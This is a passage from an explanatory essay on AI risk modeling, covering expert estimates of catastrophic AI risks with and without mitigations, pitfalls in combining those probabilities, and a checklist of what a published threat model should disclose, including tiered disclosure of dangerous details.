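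Assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers shared the highest average severity, and the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent. With "pragmatic mitigations", they still gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

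When choosing policies, the change between the two cases is more useful than the ranking. The figure for competition between developers fell from 16.6 percent to 10 percent or less, so the experts apparently thought that ordinary measures would help. A risk that stays high may need better measures, or there may be little anyone can do about it. Sarma and colleagues make a related point about forecasts in general, which is that an official can't infer from an event's 20 percent chance whether a given policy would change that chance.

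Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have imagined different ways for the same risk to reach the catastrophic threshold. The experts may also have had different policies in mind when they estimated the effect of mitigations. An expert worried about unemployment might picture slow, wide deployment, while one worried about dangerous capabilities pictures a sudden advance in a laboratory. Each picture may be consistent, but a reader who combines the five worst risks into one story would create a composite scenario.

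Adding the percentages also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Even with mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance, so the total exceeds 120 percent. The categories overlap too, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. The threshold also treats a $100 billion loss and a million deaths as equal, though the loss is less than half a percent of what the American economy produces in a year and the deaths would be far worse.

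### What a published threat model should disclose

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts about how to estimate AI risks more rigorously. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and there is no agreement on which methods qualify. Most work on catastrophic AI risks describes scenarios without giving probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which threats deserve the most attention.

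Nuclear engineers solved a similar problem by breaking an accident into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each. This works less well for AI, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect the probability of others. For a cyberattack, it can show that later steps depend on the success of earlier ones, and analysts can update it after new tests or incidents. But experts still have to estimate many of the probabilities, which is hard to do accurately.

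Whatever method the authors use, readers can only check a threat model if it includes:

- a definition of each capability that someone could test
- who has the capability, by what date and where they use it
- what the same advance gives defenders, rivals and governments
- which scenario each premise belongs to, and how likely that scenario is
- the probability of each premise, given the ones before it, and who estimated it
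- the combinations of assumptions the authors excluded, and whether they considered them impossible, unlikely or unimportant
- any premise they added to repair a conflict, and how much it lowered the overall probability
- what evidence would make them change their minds

The Centre for Future Generations did some of this, publishing definitions even for the factors it dropped. For example, it defined job loss as AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but economists may disagree about how much of a rise AI caused, so a complete definition would also include a way to measure AI's contribution.

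Some details should stay private. For example, a threat model that described every step of a biological attack could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and for tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. A company could publish its premises and probabilities but show the dangerous details only to evaluators it does not control. The workshop report also calls for institutions that keep risk models up to date.
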